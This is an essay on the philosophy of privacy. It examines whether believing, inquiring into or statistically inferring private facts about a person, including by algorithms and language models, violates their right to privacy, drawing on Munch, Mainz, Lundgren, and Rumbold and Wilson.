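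Munch had already objected to an earlier version of this view. He says that it relies on a controversial claim about rights and risk, and that Shoshana might reason so badly that she has almost no chance of learning anything about Linda. Lundgren's supporters could answer that she might still repeat what she read to someone who reasons better. They would have more trouble with the woman who buys the X-ray device, since she seems to put her neighbour's privacy at substantial risk just by buying it. For the agency's stored data, however, the risk view gives a good explanation without any theory of inquiry.

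Neither view gives much support to the idea that B violates A's right simply by believing the nurse. If every violation involves inquiry, B committed none by believing her. The looser condition gives the same result, because listening to a nurse could be a step in an inquiry, but believing her is what such an inquiry would aim at. Lundgren's view concerns actions that put privacy at risk, and B's belief is the loss of privacy itself rather than an action that risks it. Munch now writes that epistemic states, because they are states, are "not natural candidates" for rights violations, and that this is one reason why Thomson's remark about merely knowing something "sounds about right". He refers the reader to Basu for the opposing view.

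The inquiry account therefore replaces the conclusion of Munch's 2021 article if that conclusion is about the *right to privacy*. The account is compatible with a duty about belief under some other name, but gives no reason to think there is one. Munch allowed himself that fallback when he spoke of false advertising. The account does support his earlier suggestion about mental inquiry, because he counts weighing evidence, making inferences and entertaining alternative hypotheses as parts of inquiry. B may therefore violate A's right just by going back over A's sick days, which B can stop doing at any time.

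The same distinction helps with a disputed case in which a passer-by comes across someone lying naked in the street. Lundgren agrees with Persson and Savulescu that the first glimpse violates no right to privacy, but argues that continuing to look can violate one. Persson and Savulescu reply that continuing to look may well be wrong, but only as a means of getting information. On the inquiry account, a passer-by who keeps looking out of curiosity has begun to inquire, and that can violate privacy even if there is nothing left to learn.

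Persson and Savulescu would say that a right against certain means is too narrow to be a right to privacy, because everything about us might become known without anyone using those means. But a right against theft is still a right about property, even though a flood may carry the property away. Munch's account faces a different objection, which concerns beliefs formed without inquiry. A colleague with medical training might notice how A walks and see at once what is wrong, without having wondered. A loses as much privacy as if the colleague had investigated, but has no claim under the inquiry account. Only a duty about the belief itself would cover this case, and the colleague has hardly any control over that belief.

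## Inference from data, by people and by machines

The colleague who recognises A's illness from A's walk infers it from something anyone in the corridor can see. Companies make similar inferences from shopping records, photographs and social media posts, though they rely on correlations across many people instead of medical training. In 2021 Munch defended what he calls the *symmetry thesis*, which holds that inferring private facts statistically is not necessarily morally different from obtaining them directly, at least where the two kinds of evidence are about equally strong.

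Suppose A keeps medicine in a locked safe. B could X-ray the safe and get a blurred image that makes it 85% likely that the medicine is there, or B could feed A's shopping habits into a program whose prediction is just as reliable. Most people would say the X-ray violates A's right to privacy. If the symmetry thesis is true, B cannot defend the prediction merely by pointing out that it is statistical. The thesis doesn't imply that every prediction about a person is morally wrong, and the two methods may differ in some other way in a particular case.

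A hidden camera or an X-ray seems to expose a person in a way that a prediction does not. Munch imagines B watching A in the bathroom through a camera blurred by steam, and then B using an algorithm to predict what A is doing there. The camera may well seem worse, but Munch thinks this is because it produces a picture. He finds it hard to believe that the algorithm would be less worrying than the camera if it turned the same mundane data into a lifelike fake video of A in the bathroom.

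### Evidence that falls short of belief

A more serious difference is that statistical evidence may never justify outright belief. Suppose you hold one of the million tickets in a lottery that has been drawn, but you have not heard the result. You have almost certainly lost, yet many philosophers think you are not entitled to believe outright that you have. Once you read in a newspaper that another number won, you may believe it, even if newspapers misprint numbers more often than once in a million. A common explanation is that the newspaper would probably have printed your number if you had won, whereas the odds would have been the same either way. B's program is more like the odds, because it would make the same prediction if A were an exception with the same shopping habits but no medicine.

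If statistics justify only a credence rather than a belief, and only a justified belief reduces A's privacy, then B could use statistics to become 85% confident about what is in A's safe without A losing any privacy.

Munch replies by asking whether the grounds of privacy also apply to evidence that shows only that something is very probable. He argues that they do, either directly or with some plausible additions, and concludes that people have an interest in *credal privacy*, or privacy with regard to other people's credences. To his knowledge, nobody had directly raised the question before.

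He seems right about the fear of abuse, since an employer who wants to avoid sick employees is unlikely to wait for certainty. The interest in self-presentation supports a similar conclusion, because A has little left to announce to someone who is already 85% confident. The argument from relationships is weaker here. Everyone who has thought about a friend's health has some credence about it, and it would be odd if a friend let you down just by thinking it 20% likely that you were ill.

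### A numerical example

Suppose that 10% of a firm's 1,000 employees have a chronic illness. A pattern in the firm's data, some combination of log-in times and canteen purchases, appears in 80% of the employees who have the illness and 10% of those who do not. The numbers are as follows.

| | Pattern | No pattern | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Not ill | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

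B sees that A's data shows the pattern. Of the 170 employees with the pattern, 80 are ill, so the probability that A is ill has risen from 10% to about 47%. Bayes' theorem gives the same result:

*P(ill | pattern) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.17 ≈ 0.47*

A duty not to believe that A is ill does not cover this change in B's estimate. Even without that duty, B should not believe that A is ill, because A is still slightly more likely to be well. B can satisfy Munch's duty by suspending judgment and still think A nearly five times as likely to be ill as before. If B is choosing someone for a demanding project, that may be enough to make B choose somebody else.

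If the duty also covered beliefs about probabilities, it would have to forbid B from raising the estimated chance that A is ill from 10% to 47%. It could not forbid every such estimate, because B already put the chance at 10% from knowing how common the illness is in the firm, and that belief surely did not wrong A. B would therefore have to see the pattern, understand it, and still believe 10%. As with the nurse's call, B could not do that given the evidence. It would make more sense to require B not to look for the pattern, but that is an indirect duty.

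Further data makes the difficulty worse. The pattern multiplies the odds that A is ill by eight, from 1:9 to 8:9. A second pattern that is just as informative, and independent of the first among both the ill and the healthy, would raise the probability to about 88%, and a third would raise it to about 98%. B may at some point start to believe outright that A is ill, but A's prospects at work may have suffered long before then.

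The 90 healthy employees with the pattern also have a complaint, because B is as suspicious of them as of the 80 who are ill. But on the common view that nobody can lose privacy about a falsehood, they have lost no privacy about being ill. Munch discusses a similar puzzle, in which the evidence makes it extremely probable that a gay man is not gay. One might say that he has lost no privacy because the evidence is misleading, or that he has lost some because the probability is itself a fact about him. Whichever answer is right, if fear of abuse is what matters, the healthy employees need as much protection as the ill ones.

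### Sherlock Holmes at the party

Even if private facts deserve protection from inference, people often supply the evidence themselves. In 2014 Samaritans, a suicide-prevention charity in the UK and Ireland, launched an app called Radar that searched the public tweets of people whom a user followed and alerted the user to signs of distress. The charity said privacy was not an issue because the tweets were public. Many people disagreed, and the charity permanently took the app down nine days after launch.

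Rumbold and Wilson (2018), in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, argue against Thomson's view that people can waive their right to privacy without meaning to. They hold that people waive it only intentionally, so someone who publishes one fact keeps the right over any other facts they did not intend to reveal, even if others could infer them from it. In their main example, an actress called Annabel posts her DNA online to support medical research, without realising that it reveals a rare genetic disorder. A researcher called Brian works this out and tells the newspapers. Rumbold and Wilson think he violates her right to privacy.

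They then consider a version in which nobody publishes anything. Annabel meets Sherlock Holmes at a party, and he deduces her disorder from the stories she tells him. They think Holmes infringes her right if he makes any effort to deduce her disorder, even if he never tells anyone. They admit that this conclusion is surprising but are ready to accept it, at least if he knows that she wants to keep the disorder private.

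Several limits make Munch's argument easier to accept. People do not infringe anyone's privacy right by drawing inferences they cannot help, as when you taste a friend's coq au vin and realise that the friend did not spend the summer training as a chef. The right does not cover judgments of character, such as whether someone is wise or modest. An infringement may also be justified overall, for example if you work out that your sister has lost her job and tell the family so that they can support her.

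Holmes's duty forbids an effort to find something out, so he would not breach it if he saw the answer at a glance and could not help believing it. It is therefore closer to the later inquiry account than to the duty Munch describes in his article on belief.

### Mainz's Inference Principle

Mainz thinks the Holmes case counts against Rumbold and Wilson. He defends the *Inference Principle*, according to which someone who has obtained information legitimately (that is, without moral wrongdoing) can draw any inference from it without violating anyone's right to privacy.

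In Mainz's first example, Smith tells Tom over the phone that he is on dialysis, and sends pictures. Tom is a doctor and knows that people on dialysis have dysfunctional kidneys, so he concludes that Smith does. Smith did not know that this followed and would have preferred Tom not to know. Mainz holds that Tom still violates no right, because he got one premise from Smith and the other from a medical textbook. The case would be different if Tom had asked about the dialysis to exploit Smith's ignorance, because he might then have obtained Smith's premise by deception.

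In the second example, Jones keeps boring his neighbour Tim, a data scientist, with technical details about his pickup truck. Tim trains a model on public data and finds that owners of this type of truck are very likely to vote Republican. His computer then calculates that Jones is very likely to do so. Jones wanted to keep his politics private, but Mainz again sees no violation.

Mainz compares the principle to Robert Nozick's theory of justice, which holds that a distribution of goods is just if it arose from a just starting point through just steps, however unequal the result. Similarly, if Tim obtained his information legitimately and reasoned correctly, it is hard to see at what point he could have done wrong.

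The comparison is partly circular, because drawing the inference is itself one of the steps. Someone who thinks that Tim should not have calculated Jones's politics will deny that every step was legitimate. Rumbold and Wilson also describe a program called Creepy, which collects the locations attached to a person's public tweets and photographs and plots them on a map, where they cluster around the person's home, workplace and favourite places. Anyone may look at one of the photographs, but that does not seem to entitle a stranger to put them all together.

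Mainz has a better argument about what Rumbold and Wilson's view would require. If Tim knew that he would be unable to stop himself from drawing the inference, he would have some obligation to look away when Jones drove home and to put his fingers in his ears when Jones talked about the truck. This does sound absurd. But Rumbold and Wilson suggest that a duty may lapse when complying would be unreasonably burdensome, and they think other considerations can fairly easily outweigh the right. They could say that Tim has a slight reason to avoid the subject of trucks but a much stronger reason to behave like a normal neighbour.

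Mainz holds that if information was obtained legitimately, inferring something private from it cannot violate the right to privacy. Munch holds that some such inferences can, if they damage the interests that make an X-ray wrong. They could still agree that Jones loses privacy in the descriptive sense, because Mainz allows that an inference can diminish someone's privacy without violating a right. Mainz leaves a full reply to the symmetry thesis for later, but he suggests that his principle explains why people often object to X-rays and not to statistics. The person with the X-ray device gets the information illegitimately, whereas the statistician usually does not.

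This explanation fits many ordinary reactions, but it doesn't show that the reactions are correct. Munch can agree that the X-ray involves an extra wrong and still ask why A should have no complaint about a prediction that reveals just as much.

If someone obtained the information illegitimately, the Inference Principle does not settle whether inferring something from it is a further violation. It implies only that an inference cannot violate the right to privacy unless something went wrong when the person acquired the premises. Munch's argument doesn't depend on an earlier wrong. Someone who stole A's shopping records and used them to predict A's illness could violate A's right once by taking the records and again by making the prediction.

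Mainz concedes that much of the personal information behind real inferences may have been obtained illegitimately. Facebook, for example, has asked users to import their contacts, which gave it names and details of people who never agreed to share them. It has used such data to infer things about people with no Facebook account. The Inference Principle therefore permits a great deal in theory but may justify the inferences of fewer existing companies than it first appears to.

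### Who has the duty when a machine makes the prediction

In Mainz's second example, Tim's computer connects the truck with the vote, and Tim only reads the result. Someone who thinks Tim's own reasoning could wrong Jones might still find nothing wrong with Tim reading a number on a screen.

According to *Beyond PII* (2025), language models have made it possible to infer traits such as age, income and location from text at scale, and more accurately than before. People who try to remove the revealing details from their writing often find the work too tedious to do well.

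In *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025), researchers tested six models that accept images as well as text on twelve personal attributes. They used a synthetic benchmark called PRISM and scored the models from 0 to 100, first with text alone and then with images added. With images, several models scored above 95 for sex, and Gemini reached 99.82. For age, the scores from text alone ranged from 2.62 to 13.07. No model reached 6 for income.

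The models did best at identifying something most people can see in a photograph, a task closer to looking than to statistical inference. The income scores suggest that facts people usually keep to themselves were much harder to infer, at least from this material and with 2025 models.

An algorithm's high accuracy is not enough by itself to determine what someone should believe about a particular person. Munch mentions algorithms that infer sexual orientation from a photograph of a face with up to 91% accuracy. If a system classified 91% of gay people and 91% of straight people correctly, and 5% of the population were gay, only about 35% of the people it labeled as gay would be gay.

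Suppose that A's employer buys a model that predicts chronic illness from employees' data. A developer trained the model, the personnel department runs it on A's records, and a manager reads the result. If the model has no beliefs, it cannot have a duty not to believe that A is ill, so any duty must fall on the people or organisations involved.

The developer may never form a belief about A. By training the model, the developer learns at most that certain log-in times go with a certain illness. On the inquiry account, this resembles buying an X-ray device, since the developer has made a means of inquiring into A's health but has not yet used it. The developer may still have other duties, such as not training the model on records that people never agreed to share, or not selling it to employers who will obviously abuse it.

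The personnel department inquires into A's health when it runs the model on A's records, and on the inquiry account this can violate A's right even if nobody opens the result. Mühlhoff (2023) similarly argues in *Predictive Privacy* that using the data of many others to predict personal information about someone violates that person's predictive privacy if it is done without their knowledge or against their will. A duty not to run the model avoids the problem of doxastic involuntarism, because the department can decide not to run it.

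Only the manager who reads the result is an obvious candidate for a direct duty not to believe. The firm might be another, because Munch accepts that groups can inquire and know things. But if the result is a probability of 47%, the duty not to believe leaves the manager free to take the number seriously. The manager could also respect A's privacy much more easily by not opening the file.

The firm could do without the manager and let the software remove A from the list of candidates for promotion. Then perhaps nobody believes that A is ill, or even has a credence about it, but A still loses the promotion. A duty about belief doesn't protect A here, though a duty not to make the prediction, or not to act on it, would.

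### When one person's data reveals another's

The model could predict A's illness only because it had data about other people, and sometimes one other person's data is enough. In *The Moral Significance of Privacy Dependencies*, Munch and Mainz imagine that Peter takes a genetic test, learns that he is predisposed to a heart disease, and announces it on social media. His identical twin, Carl, already knew that he had the same predisposition but had told nobody. Carl accuses Peter of violating his right to privacy. Peter answers that he is allowed to share facts about himself.

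Munch and Mainz accept that Carl may have a point, but they reject a general duty not to share information from which others could infer something about a third person. They argue that a right should not impose duties whose limits people cannot know. In one of their examples, Miles tells a friend that he is worried about his brother, but takes care not to mention anything medical. The friend has read a lot of medical research and works out what is wrong. If Miles had a duty to prevent this, he would have wronged his brother by a mistake he could hardly have avoided.

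Carl's case is different because it is common knowledge that identical twins share their genes. Peter knows what people will infer, and they know that he knows. Organisations that release anonymised databases may also have duties to the people in them, because they can find out how easily others could identify those people.

The same uncertainty affects which rights people waive when they talk about themselves. If Milton tells his friend Miriam where he spent the summer, he cannot foresee everything she might infer from it. Munch and Mainz conclude that he does not waive whatever right he may have against such inferences. This is hard to reconcile with Mainz's earlier Inference Principle, which says that people who waive their right over some information also waive it over anything inferred from it. Mainz can keep the principle, but he would have to say that Milton never had a right against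 inferences.

This does not excuse the companies that make the predictions. Munch and Mainz leave open whether those who routinely exploit such connections have a duty not to, and whether people owe it to one another to support stricter privacy laws. Their argument gives some support to the first duty. Miles could not know what his friend would infer, but a firm that has tested its model knows what the model can reveal.

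In his dissertation, Munch writes that his findings "may suggest" a compelling case for a legal ban on using algorithms to predict private information without a legitimate cause. He does not say which causes are legitimate, which would make a large difference to what the ban covers. Rumbold and Wilson think an app like Radar violates privacy, even though preventing suicide is about as good a cause as one could have. But they would allow researchers to predict from tweets who has flu, mainly because few people mind others knowing they have it.

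Mainz draws nearly the opposite conclusion for the law. He thinks that if the law should follow morality, privacy and data protection law should probably not cover inferences from legitimately obtained information. He could still support a ban on certain uses of predictions, since he accepts that targeted political advertising, for example, may be wrongful manipulation. He could therefore agree that A's employer must not refuse A a promotion because of the model's prediction. Unlike Munch, he would hold that making the prediction does not violate A's privacy if the employer obtained the data legitimately.
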